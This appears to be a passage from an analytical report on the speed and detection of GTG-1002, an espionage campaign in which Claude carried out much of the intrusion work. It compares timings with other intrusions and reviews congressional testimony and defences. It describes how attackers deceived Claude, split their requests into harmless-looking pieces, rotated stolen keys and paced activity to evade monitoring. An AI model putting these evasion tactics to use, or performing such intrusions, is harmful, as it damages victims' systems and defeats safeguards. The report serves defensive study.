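MITRE's catalogue entry is one of these. It lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, and every description cites the same source and closely follows Anthropic's report. It contains no speed figures. The entry goes beyond the report in one line, which says the stolen data left the victims' systems "over Claude". Anthropic wrote only that Claude downloaded results to a "local system". MITRE gives no separate evidence for its version, so it is probably an interpretation. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and hacking groups run by the German research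 organisation Fraunhofer, files GTG-1002 under Anthropic's report.

Graham's testimony has more weight because lying to Congress under oath is a crime, which makes deliberate invention less likely. But he could still have repeated an honest mistake in Anthropic's analysis, which Klein's team carried out, not his own. No committee member asked how Anthropic had measured the pace of the attack. When Representative Dale Strong asked what CISA and its parent department could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with that, so it remains unclear whether any agency had checked the findings.

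The other witnesses at the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing did not confirm the findings either. Coates cited Anthropic's blog post as his source. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, spoke of "the attack described by Anthropic" and did not say in his answers whether Google had seen any trace of it. He reported that Google had found malware that uses language models while it runs. This is independent evidence that attackers use AI, but in other operations.

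In March 2026, Gabbard (2026), the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that AI would make cyber operations faster and more effective. Her written statement gave one example, a data-extortion operation in August 2025 against governments, healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions. Those details match the operation of the lone extortionist whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002. Gabbard's written statement does not link the operation to China, but Defense One (2026) described it as "China-run", so a reader could easily mistake it for the espionage campaign.

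Her omission of GTG-1002 is little reason to doubt it. The same statement leaves out Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group behind break-ins at American telephone companies, whose existence is hardly in question. The US authorities may also have unpublished evidence, since Anthropic says it coordinated with them during the investigation.

Anthropic's Russia-linked case of 2026 is an example of what confirmation can look like. Anthropic cited an investigation by Microsoft when it described the case, Martin reported. An account is much harder to dismiss when two companies have observed the same hackers from different positions. But Microsoft would not normally see what happens inside a Claude session, so its investigation is better evidence about the intrusions than about the AI's speed.

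### What would test the speed

Anthropic is the only source for all the figures on GTG-1002's speed, including the peak of several requests per second, the hours Claude worked in the two timed examples, the minutes operators spent on reviews, and the four to six decisions per campaign. It is also the only source for the AI's 80 to 90 percent share of the work and the comparison with a ten-person team.

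Some of Anthropic's claims about speed are more doubtful than others. The company could count requests and read the times of messages directly from its own logs, so an honest count should be roughly right once it has defined a request. The comparison with a ten-person team and the claim that Claude took "a fraction of the time" are judgements about how long people would have needed for the same work. Because people never did that work, even complete logs could not show whether those judgements are right.

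Different kinds of evidence would therefore answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it could test | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Whether an organisation was a target | How fast the intruder worked |
| A victim's timed records | Time from break-in to lateral movement or data theft | Whether a person, a script or Claude chose each step |
| Anthropic's usage logs | Request rates, and how long Claude worked between instructions | What operators and other tools did outside Claude |
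| The attack framework's code | Which steps the software fixed in advance | How long each step took in practice |
| A timed trial against people and scripts | How much time the AI saves | What GTG-1002 actually did |

Anthropic could release a useful part of its logs without naming victims or revealing attack methods. For each event, it would need to give only the time, a code for the session, a code for the target, and a label such as "call to the model", "tool call" or "new instruction". Outsiders could then work out how long the peak lasted, whether Claude worked through the night, and how often finished work sat unread. The release would have to cover every session, including failed ones, because a selection of the fastest would prove little.

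Such a log would have one serious weakness. Anthropic could mislabel instructions, because those the framework sent to Claude can look like ones an operator typed. If it labelled a person's instructions as automatic, Claude would look more independent than it was. An auditor who read a sample of the instructions in confidence could estimate how often that happened.

Outsiders could run a timed trial without Anthropic's help. Researchers at New York University built a similar framework in 2025, using a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. A team with such a framework could time an attack on a practice network with the AI making the decisions, and compare it with attacks on the same network by ordinary scripts and by skilled people working by hand. The differences in time would answer Easterly's question for that network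 and show whether the hours Anthropic reported are believable.

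## How the speed compares with other intrusions and tests

Criminals often move from one computer to another faster than Claude completed a single stage of GTG-1002's attacks. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reported that criminal groups' breakout time, from first access to first lateral movement, averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest was 27 seconds. By Anthropic's account, Claude needed 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a weakness, and 2 to 6 hours to extract a database.

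A stage lasting hours is therefore no evidence of superhuman speed. The comparison doesn't show that GTG-1002 was slow, though, because the times cover different parts of an intrusion.

### Breakout times in 2025

*Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), the annual report of CrowdStrike's competitor ReliaQuest, supports CrowdStrike's average. It drew on thousands of incidents from 2025 and reported an average breakout time of 34 minutes and a fastest time of 4 minutes. The two companies' averages are within five minutes of each other, but their fastest times differ by a factor of nine. The averages are the better guide because each fastest time comes from a single intrusion.

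Intruders were speeding up well before anyone reported an AI-run campaign. The average breakout time that CrowdStrike reported fell almost 60 percent, from 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report to 48 minutes in its 2025 report, according to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*. It then fell another 40 percent, to 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike expresses as a 65 percent increase in speed.

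It is unclear how much of the latest fall came from AI. In February 2026 CrowdStrike attributed much of it to AI. In September its chief executive, George Kurtz, said he had been wrong to call the 27-second breakout machine speed, and described it as "human speed with better tools". *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, said the company did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI (Kutscher, 2026). The 2025 figures are therefore a fair baseline for people using conventional tools, although some of them had help from a chatbot.

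Attackers can also steal data quickly. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike investigated, they began taking data within four minutes of first access, and ReliaQuest's fastest case took six. Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 72 minutes from first access to data theft "in the fastest cases", which probably refers to a group of fast intrusions rather than a single record.

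All these companies sell protection against fast attackers, so they have a reason to headline their most alarming number. This is less of a problem for the averages than for the record times.

### What the breakout clock leaves out

Breakout time runs from when an attacker gets in to when they move to a second computer. Claude's 1 to 4 hours included scanning the target and preparing the attack code, so most of that time may have passed before breakout time would have started. A criminal who spent a week looking for a way into a company, then moved to a second computer 27 seconds after getting in, would still have a breakout time of 27 seconds.

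The times given for data theft also end at different points. CrowdStrike's four minutes run only until the first data leaves the network, so they leave out the time an attacker needs to read what was stolen. Claude's 2 to 6 hours include sorting and summarising the data.

Many fast intruders also start with high-level privileges, so they can skip the stage of gaining more powerful access. Feminella and Keyes found that attackers had such privileges from the outset in 47 percent of incidents, for example because they had tricked an IT help desk into resetting an administrator's password. GTG-1002 often had to collect its credentials inside the network and test them one by one.

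Preparation can shrink a measured time almost to nothing. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, which steals the data or demands a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that this is because the first group now often installs the second group's malware or network connections during the original break-in. GTG-1002's framework was also this kind of preparation.

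The measured time starts when the software's maker releases a fix, so it is negative if attackers exploit the weakness before then. Mandiant estimates that the average in 2025 was minus seven days.

Sample size also affects the fastest time observed. If one intrusion in a thousand had a breakout time under a minute, a company that investigated 5,000 intrusions would expect to see about five of them. A group with four successful break-ins would have a 0.4 percent chance of having even one. GTG-1002 may have broken into only about four organisations, so it would have been unlikely to set a record, with or without AI.

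Finally, CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes covers only criminals, and spies have different aims. Kutscher writes that criminal groups were optimising for immediate impact while espionage groups optimised for "extreme persistence". In the espionage cases Mandiant investigated, intruders had been inside for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all its cases. It would be fairer to compare GTG-1002 with other espionage groups doing the same work by hand. Moving between computers in seconds might be a mistake for such groups, since it is more likely to attract attention.

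### Anthropic's cases from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published more timings from operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of them come from criminal operations rather than espionage.

The shortest precise time is about three hours, in an intrusion by someone Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. The attacker began with a single stolen developer token, a string of characters that lets a program log in without a password. By the end of the three hours, the attacker had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment, the rented computers and storage that ran the company's systems.

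The three hours run from having a working credential to gaining full control, before most of the data theft. This interval is closer to a breakout time than either of GTG-1002's examples, but it covers more, because an intruder can move to a second machine long before controlling everything. Three hours is impressive if the token originally gave access to little, but a competent person might have done the same in an afternoon if it belonged to a developer with wide permissions. Anthropic did not state the token's permissions or estimate how long people would have needed.

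Another intrusion by the same collective, at an enterprise software company, took "only hours" from first access to bulk data theft. In its closing discussion, Anthropic refers to breaches completed in two to three hours. Even two hours is longer than the 72 minutes that Unit 42 reported for its fastest cases, which it measured between similar start and end points.

In a third ShinyHunters case, which involved more victims, the attackers broke into a company that provides software over the internet and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's sign-in service in about 34 hours. The tokens came from more than 40 corporate tenants, which are customers' separate areas of a shared cloud service.

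Dividing 34 hours by 40 gives 51 minutes per tenant, a figure that shows how much one intrusion can yield but is a poor measure of how quickly an AI agent can break in. The tokens came from a session store, a database in which a service keeps track of who is logged in, so the attackers did not have to break into each company separately. An ordinary program can copy 2,100 database entries in seconds. The 34 hours must therefore have gone mostly on other work, such as finding the store, getting access to it or sorting its contents.

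In a later case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. GTG-1002 attacked a similar number of targets in at most about three and a half weeks, counting from the first attack Anthropic could confirm to the end of its investigation. At first glance, the criminal was about six times as fast.

The two sets of thirty targets differed, however. The criminal had found one method that worked and repeated it against every company with small changes, whereas GTG-1002's targets ranged from chemical manufacturers to government agencies. Reusing one method is quicker than working out a different attack for each target. Anthropic also wrote that the companies were attacked, which does not mean they were breached, and that the criminal never reached the main goal, access to an unreleased Claude model. If the attacks had run one after another around the clock,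 each would have taken about 3.2 hours on average. They probably overlapped, so each could have taken longer.

A French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for political reasons, got into a larger share of targets than GTG-1002 did. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14, or a third, in a campaign of about a month. GTG-1002 got into at most 13 percent of its targets. The hacktivist's targets included campaign websites and small media outlets, which were presumably easier to break into than a large technology company, so the difference does not necessarily mean that the AI had improved.

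### The spread of the 2025 method

Anthropic's broadest finding is that GTG-1002's way of working has since "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated": suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and people with political motives.

Some of the newer groups also removed the overnight waits that slowed GTG-1002. In one espionage operation, probably run from the Chinese city of Changsha, AI agents kept searching for software flaws and collecting documents while their operators were away. Thirteen of the collecting agents ran on a fixed schedule. The operators took part in live intrusions themselves, so the round-the-clock work was mostly preparation and collection.

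The finding doesn't show that most criminals or most spies now work this way. Anthropic chose the cases as the most notable it had seen, and one good example in each class would make the finding true. Anthropic also wrote that human operators directed every step in several of its most serious cases, so handing more of the work to AI did not reliably make an attack more harmful.

Other companies' evidence suggests that AI-run intrusions were still a minority. Rapid7, a security company, found that people drove most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology allowed. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), an annual report on real attacks, concludes that the excitement about AI had brought no "sea change for practical defense". But Columbus reports that, with weeks left in 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many agent-run intrusions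 in the second half of the year as in the first. These findings are compatible if agent-run intrusions were rare at first and are increasing quickly.

### Intrusions that other companies timed

Until 2026, nearly everything known about the speed of AI-run intrusions came from Anthropic. Other investigators have since timed intrusions they examined themselves, in several cases with evidence that did not depend on an AI company's logs.

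Unit 42 investigated a ransomware attack in which AI agents took over much of a company's network in less than ten hours. According to its report, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker got in through a public interface meant for other programs, and an agent mapped the internal systems. Other agents searched the company's source code for passwords, used what they found to seize administrator credentials, and finally took control of the company's own cloud AI services. The attacker also had an agent write the victim an 80-page report on its security failings.

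Unlike Anthropic, Unit 42 gave a human baseline, estimating that work on this scale would normally take several red teams (specialists whom companies hire to attack them as a test) about two weeks. By that estimate, the attack was at least 34 times as fast if all 336 hours in two weeks count, or 8 times as fast if the teams worked eight hours a day with weekends off, for a total of 80 hours. Unlike criminals, hired testers also have to avoid damaging anything and agree their steps with the client.

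In the fastest cases Unit 42 had investigated in 2025, intruders took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft, so ten hours is not fast by comparison. But the agents did much more in their ten hours, using more than 50 techniques and setting up several independent ways back into the network. The result is better evidence that AI lets one attacker do many things at once than that it gets the attacker to the data faster.

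Unit 42 wrote that the human attacker in this case set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, called it "a human-directed intrusion in which AI orchestrated delegated tactical work", according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*. A similar description would fit GTG-1002.

CrowdStrike timed a smaller part of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The network's defences blocked an AI agent's first attempt. According to Columbus, the agent switched to a different approach 29 seconds later and targeted the domain controller, the server that manages user accounts. After another 17 minutes it had extracted five password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords that an attacker can sometimes crack or use directly.

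The 29 seconds may be the most useful figure in this comparison, although it covers the least. It is how long an agent took to react to a failure and try something else. Anthropic had said that Claude could do this in the GTG-1002 campaign, but not how quickly. A person with a second plan ready could switch just as fast, but someone who had to read the error, work out what had gone wrong and look up an alternative would usually need several minutes. The figure comes from only one event, though, and neither time includes the initial break-in.

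CrowdStrike read the agents' working files, which the attackers had left in folders that anyone on the internet could open. It found Claude Code in this case and in three others from May to August 2026. In the Argentine campaign, one Claude Code agent chose the next task and another carried it out. The attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. This evidence shows, without relying on Anthropic, that people outside the company can build something similar to GTG-1002's system and that it works on real networks, though it doesn't confirm anything about GTG-1002 itself.

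An AI-run campaign may also take little work to build. Two of the four attackers had sophisticated software around the model and two had simple set-ups. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that the attackers with simple set-ups also got into numerous organisations, and that CrowdStrike no longer saw engineering complexity as the main barrier to running such a campaign at scale. An attacker who can skip most of the building saves time that none of the measures of speed would include.

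The closest successor to GTG-1002 is a campaign by a China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group combined ARTEX, a framework for AI-run security testing, with the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). In the 11 days from 17 October, a single control server directed attacks at organisations in at least 14 countries. The group gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably compromised a third.

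The 200 organisations are the total for the whole campaign, so they can't be combined with the 11 days, which apply to only one server. Vapor Panda went after more than six times as many organisations as GTG-1002, which fits the idea that AI agents help spies most by letting them work on many targets at once.

### Commands per hour

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, told Columbus that people at a keyboard issue dozens of commands an hour, while AI agents issue about 1,500. If "dozens" means 24 to 99, the agents are about 15 to 62 times as fast.

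This figure is also an outside check on GTG-1002's request rate. A rate of 1,500 an hour is one command every 2.4 seconds. If Meyers meant a single agent's output, and one of Anthropic's requests was roughly one command, five agents together would slightly exceed two requests per second, and 22 would exceed nine. A framework built to run many sessions could easily do that, so Anthropic's corrected figure is ordinary by 2026 standards. The original figure, even at only 1,000 requests per second, would have needed 2,400 agents.

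An AI agent can react quickly without issuing commands at a high rate, as a case from Amazon shows. Amazon runs honeypots, decoy computers left open to attack so that it can watch what intruders do. In July 2026 an AI agent carried out what Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, called a full cyberattack on one of them in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The agent could respond in under half a second, but the honeypot logged 94 events, none with a syntax error, at an average of about one every eight seconds.

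The half-second reaction time makes the attack look much faster than it was. An agent that took half a second over each of 94 steps would finish in 47 seconds, but the attack took 762 seconds, or about eight seconds per step. Much of the remaining time was probably spent waiting for programs to finish, or on steps that needed more processing by the model. Some of the fastest responses may have come from a script, since half a second is very little time for a language model to read a result and write the next command.

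Twelve minutes is still quick for a complete attack, but a honeypot is meant to be broken into, and Amazon has no reason to make that difficult. Columbus doesn't specify which events mark the start and end of the twelve minutes, so the figure can't be compared directly with a breakout time or with the hours Claude took.

### A simulated attack in 25 minutes

Real intrusions differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate AI's effect on speed. A controlled test can keep the network and the goal the same, but the best-known timed test left out the most important part of such a comparison.

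In 2025 Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 built an attack framework to find out what criminals might do with AI agents. *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* describes a chain of agents that each specialize in one stage of an attack and adjust their tactics to the results they get. Unit 42 used AI at every stage of a simulated ransomware attack and got from the first compromise to data theft in 25 minutes, according to CXO Insight ME, a technology magazine that carried the company's account.

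Unit 42 called this a hundredfold increase in speed over real attacks in 2024, which took two days on average to get from compromise to data theft. Two days is 2,880 minutes, about 115 times as long as 25 minutes, so the arithmetic is right.

The comparison itself is much weaker. In a real attack, part of the two days may pass with nobody doing anything, because the criminals are asleep, busy with another victim or waiting to sell their access. A simulation has no such gaps. Unit 42 also found that one in five real attacks in 2024 had taken less than an hour. The simulated attack was only 2.4 times as fast as a one-hour attack, and much slower than the quickest thefts of 2025, which took four and six minutes.

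Unit 42's test shows that AI agents can complete such an attack quickly under favourable conditions, but not how much faster they are than people. To measure that, Unit 42 would have to compare the 25 minutes with the time a skilled team needed on the same simulated network. The Stanford test that Michael Coates described to the House Committee on Homeland Security came closer, because the agent and the professionals worked on the same network, but the results he gave did not include how long each took.

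### Why there is no average for AI-run intrusions

CrowdStrike can calculate an average breakout time for criminals because it can label many intrusions as criminal. An average for AI-run intrusions would need a similar label, which MITRE ATT&CK still lacked in June 2026.

Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 observations from their 832 banned accounts to existing entries in the catalogue. But the catalogue had no entry for the behaviour they thought determined how fast and how widely the most dangerous attackers could operate, such as an AI orchestrating a whole attack or deciding in real time where to go next.

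Two intrusions that used the same thirty techniques in the same order would look identical in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, even if a person typed the commands in one over two weeks and agents completed the other overnight. An analyst who wanted to compare their speeds would have to go back to the original records and work out, case by case, who or what made the decisions. Unit 42 partly avoided this problem in its ten-hour case by also using ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalogue for attacks that involve AI, where it filed one step as "AI-Automated Reconnaissance". That label shows that AI took part in the step, but not how long the step took or whether a person approved it. Anthropic was discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE in June 2026.

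The same study gives another reason not to treat breakout times as a measure of AI's effect. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 percent) used Claude for lateral movement, the step that marks the end of breakout time, while 69 percent used it to develop malware and other tools before an attack. AI could therefore have saved most of these attackers days of preparation without changing their breakout times. GTG-1002 was among the few that used AI both before and after breaking in.

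CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time altogether, though it has not agreed on a replacement. Its president, Michael Sentonas, said in September 2026 that there was "no gap left to measure", but an average of 29 minutes is still a measurable gap. Breakout time is a poor measure for AI agents because it records only the first move to another computer. An agent that moved after 29 minutes and then worked on fifty systems at once would get the same score as a person who moved after 29 minutes and then stopped.

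### The timings side by side

The table lists the main timings with their start and end points. Only timings with the same start and end points are directly comparable, and even those can differ in the type of victim and the attacker's initial access.

| Case | What the clock covers | Time | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups in 2025, average | First access to first lateral movement | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
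| Criminal groups in 2025, fastest | First access to first lateral movement | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| ReliaQuest's incidents in 2025, average | First access to first lateral movement | 34 minutes | Feminella and Keyes |
| ReliaQuest's incidents in 2025, fastest | First access to first lateral movement | 4 minutes | Feminella and Keyes |
| Unit 42's fastest cases | First access to data theft | 72 minutes | Unit 42, according to Columbus |
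| GTG-1002, finding and exploiting a weakness | Start of scanning to exploring the systems inside | 1 to 4 hours, plus 2 to 10 minutes of review | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002, extracting a database | Login with stolen credentials to a summary of the data | 2 to 6 hours, plus 5 to 20 minutes of review | Anthropic |
| ShinyHunters, cloud takeover | Stolen developer token to full administrative control | About 3 hours | Anthropic |
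| ShinyHunters, login tokens | Theft of tokens from more than 40 tenants; exact start not given | About 34 hours | Anthropic |
| Campaign against AI companies | Attacks on about thirty companies, not all successful | About 4 days | Anthropic |
| Ransomware attack with AI agents | Break-in through a public interface to control of cloud AI services | Under 10 hours | Unit 42 |
| Argentine healthcare organisation | Blocked attempt to a new approach | 29 seconds | CrowdStrike, according to Columbus |
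| Argentine healthcare organisation | New approach to five password hashes | 17 minutes | CrowdStrike, according to Columbus |
| Amazon's honeypot | A "full cyber attack"; start and end not given | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon, according to Columbus |
| Simulated ransomware attack | First compromise to data theft | 25 minutes | Unit 42, according to CXO Insight ME |

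## How fast the campaign was detected and stopped

Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice the campaign, while each stage that was timed lasted only a few hours. It then spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached and closing accounts. This response was quick for an espionage case, but the group still had time to finish several intrusions.

### From the first attack to the last ban

Anthropic runs several automated systems that look for misuse. Some are classifiers, models that flag suspicious requests, and others are YARA rules, which search text or files for known patterns. Graham said in his written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security that an alarm from one of these systems had prompted people to investigate immediately, but he did not say which one.

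The two weeks before the alarm and the ten days after it add up to at most 24 days, but the start and end of that period are uncertain. It starts with the first attack Anthropic could confirm, and the group may have begun earlier. Anthropic wrote that it banned accounts "as they were identified", so some could have stayed active for days after the alarm. The company has not given the date of the last ban.

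The bans ended only Claude's part in the campaign. The extra account that Claude had created in the database example could still let the group back in, and other teams may already have taken over the group's access. Each victim had to remove the intruders from its own network, and nobody has published how long that took.

### What the group could do in two weeks

Two weeks contain ten working days. A nine-to-six day with a lunch break has about eight working hours, so the operators had about 80 hours before the alarm. The two timed stages, including the operator's reviews, take about 3.1 to 10.5 hours per target. If the group attacked one target at a time, it could have completed about 8 to 26 runs:

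80 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 7.6 and 80 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 25.8

This estimate assumes that every attack succeeds, that an operator is always ready, and that work can stop in the evening and resume in the morning. It also leaves out the untimed stage between the two examples. If each run had to wait two nights for a person, it would spread over three working days, and only three runs would fit. Working on three targets at once would raise the range to about 23 to 77.

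GTG-1002 got into four organisations at most, because most of its attempts failed. The calculation is more useful for judging how fast detection would have to be. At the faster end of the range, one or two complete runs could have finished before an alarm at the end of the first working day. Anthropic would have had to act within about three hours to interrupt the fastest run.

Anthropic's ten-day response included about seven working days, or 56 working hours. If the group had kept a working account until the end, it could have completed another 5 to 18 runs after Anthropic knew about the campaign.

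### Magaziner's question

At the House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection took so long and how Anthropic could be faster next time. Graham first noted that the company did catch the attack, then said the group had disguised its connections, deceived Claude and split the attack into small parts that looked harmless on their own. Because the parts were spread over many accounts, someone reviewing a single account might have seen only a request to check whether a login worked, which an honest administrator could also make.

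Magaziner replied that a request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged instantly. But many honest people make the same request. Suppose one in 1,000 of these requests comes from an attacker, and a filter catches 99 percent of the malicious ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 99 malicious and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. This example is invented, but it shows why an AI company may want to wait for a pattern across several requests before it bans anyone, even though that delays the ban.

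Magaziner moved on to regulation before Graham had explained how Anthropic would detect the next attack sooner.

In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, considered two weeks a fast response given how hard the campaign was to detect. He was more worried about what an AI system making "thousands of requests per second" could do in that time. Anthropic had corrected that figure a month before the hearing, but his concern holds at the lower rate too, because the group had 80 working hours either way.

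### What Anthropic and the victims could see

Defenders could catch this campaign either at Anthropic or in the victims' networks. Anthropic could see the instructions to Claude, Claude's tool calls and their results across all targets. Each victim could see the connections, logins and commands that reached its own machines, but not who or what had chosen them.

The campaign's opening stages included scanning the targets and testing attack code against them, both of which sent traffic to the targets' computers. Lee argues that the targets' security teams never saw the opening stages because these took place inside Anthropic's systems, but that is true only of writing the code. A target that recorded incoming connections would have had a record of this traffic, although scans are so common that security teams often ignore them.

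A fast attack leaves less time to react in both places. If an analyst opens an alert after four hours, Claude may already have finished a stage. But speed also produces patterns of activity that human attackers rarely produce. Anthropic reported that Claude systematically tried stolen credentials on internal databases, logging systems and other services. A person with a stolen password would more likely try a few promising machines, so a company could set an alarm for any account used to try logging in to forty systems in five minutes.

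Kutscher advises companies to take this general approach and look for departures from normal behaviour, such as unusual bulk requests, rather than relying only on known addresses and file fingerprints. An alarm triggered by unusual behaviour can work even if nobody has seen the attacker before.

Speed is a weaker sign of misuse for an AI company, because legitimate customers also run many agents at once. Counting techniques does not help much either, because GTG-1002 used an ordinary number of them. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is therefore developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many steps by themselves, decide where to go next inside a network, or work through outside tools.

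Anthropic attributed its detection of the campaign in September 2025 to "the sustained nature of the attack", which could mean that the attack went on for many days, involved many requests, or both. Nobody has said that its speed led to its detection. If detection depended on the number of days and took two weeks, a group working around the clock would have had 336 hours before being detected, instead of the 80 hours in two ordinary work weeks, but if it depended on the number of requests, the same group would have been detected sooner.

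Attackers can also slow down to avoid an alarm based on speed. The alarm would still be useful even if it never went off, because slowing down delays their attacks. But an attacker with enough agents could run thirty slow attacks at the same time. Each victim would see activity at a human pace, and only the AI company could see the total.

### Whether any victim noticed

Anthropic did not say in its report whether any of the organisations it notified had already found the intruders, and no victim has publicly said that it had. Security teams may have noticed and blocked some of the failed attempts, or Claude may have found no way in.

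Many organisations learn of an intrusion from someone else. According to Kutscher, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 43 percent the year before.

The median time that intruders went undetected rose to 14 days, from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers. It also found some intruders hiding in edge devices, such as routers, which usually lack standard monitoring. Kutscher reports that intruders who used one piece of malware on such devices stayed for nearly 400 days. A company that deletes its logs after the usual 90 days would have no record of how those intruders got in.

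Anthropic's two weeks match Mandiant's overall median of 14 days and are far below its espionage median of 122 days, but the measurements differ. Mandiant measures how long an intruder was inside one victim's network, whereas Anthropic measured from the first confirmed attack on any target. If GTG-1002 breached an organisation on the first day and Anthropic notified that organisation on the last, the intruders had up to 24 days inside. An organisation breached just before Anthropic detected the campaign could have been notified within a day or two. Even 24 days is about a fifth of the espionage median, so Anthropic's warning probably reached some victims long before they would have found the intruders themselves.

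That advantage depends on attackers using a model that someone else runs. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic could detect the group because the group had to use Anthropic's systems. If the group had run a model on its own computers, only its victims could have detected the attacks.

### Blocking requests as they arrive

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had improved its classifiers and was prototyping early-detection systems for autonomous attacks. It was also working on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models had safeguards that blocked some requests in real time. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives mass data exfiltration and writing ransomware as examples of activities blocked by default.

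Blocking a request immediately avoids the wait for a human investigation. But it works best on plainly harmful requests, and GTG-1002 made its requests look harmless. A filter might stop Claude from copying an entire customer database but let it test a stolen password, so Anthropic still has to look for patterns over longer periods.

Anthropic has not published how quickly it detected any of the later campaigns, and its September 2026 report gives only a few indications of how long misuse lasted. One attacker used a stolen API key, a code that lets a program use Claude at the key owner's expense, for about three weeks. The French-speaking hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Neither figure is a detection time, and the hacktivist was active in spring 2026, possibly before some of the new safeguards were in place. Even after the GTG-1002 case, though, misuse could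 still go on for weeks.

Stolen keys also make speed harder to use as a clue. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. A busy company's account might make several requests per second on an ordinary day.

### Hansen's case for automated defence

Royal Hansen, the Google vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that there are "far more defenders in the world than there are attackers", but that defenders need the same automation as attackers. In his view, defenders can find and fix weaknesses with the same tools that attackers use to find them.

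Hansen's best example was Big Sleep, a Google AI system that searches for unknown software flaws. It found one that attackers already knew about and planned to use, and Google reported it for repair before they could. Another Google system, CodeMender, writes fixes and checks that they work. When Representative Morgan Luttrell pointed out that Anthropic had needed people to find the campaign, Hansen answered that Google had used earlier forms of AI to protect Gmail and Chrome for almost a decade with "no humans involved".

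Google can update Gmail at any time, but most organisations depend on software that others wrote, often running on old machines. Hansen acknowledged this, saying that defenders would have to modernise before they could use AI at the necessary scale. Google sells cloud services to companies that want to modernise, so he also had a commercial reason to recommend it.

Installing a fix is often the slowest part of repairing a flaw. Coates told the House Committee on Homeland Security that many organisations had long known about their weaknesses but could not test and deploy fixes quickly enough. He cited the 2025 edition of an annual data breach study by Verizon, the American telecommunications company, which found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws in their edge devices and that the median fix took 32 days. The median time in which attackers could begin mass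 exploitation of flaws on a US government watch list was five days.

In the next edition, attackers exploited software flaws in 31 percent of the incidents Verizon analysed, while stolen passwords accounted for 13 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of critical flaws.

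If preparing a fix took two of the 32 days, and testing, approving and installing it took the other 30, an AI that prepared the fix instantly would reduce the total by only 6 percent. To save more time, organisations would also have to automate the testing or install fixes without a person's approval.

Defenders have good reason to be careful about what they automate. A faulty update can shut down a hospital's computers, whereas an attacker usually loses little when an attempt fails. It is safer to automate steps that people can easily reverse, such as suspending a suspicious login until someone has checked it.

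Lee argues that European data-protection rules slow even these steps, stretching containment from seconds to minutes, because they require human oversight of some automated decisions. A delay of a few minutes would have mattered little against GTG-1002, whose stages took hours, but it could be decisive against a criminal who moves to a second computer in 27 seconds.

Lee also criticised the witnesses for recommending more information sharing, which he called a human solution to a problem that no longer moves at human speed. He put AI-driven attacks at 47 times human speed and said he had halved an estimate of 120 to 158 times to be conservative. Half of that range is 60 to 79, so it is unclear where 47 came from. Sharing information is too slow to stop an attack that takes minutes, but GTG-1002's campaign lasted for weeks. A warning after three days could have helped any organisation the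 group had not yet entered.

AI companies' safeguards can slow defenders down. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days to security professionals who apply to have fewer requests blocked, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. A security team that applied only after finding an intruder could therefore face the usual blocks for more than a week.
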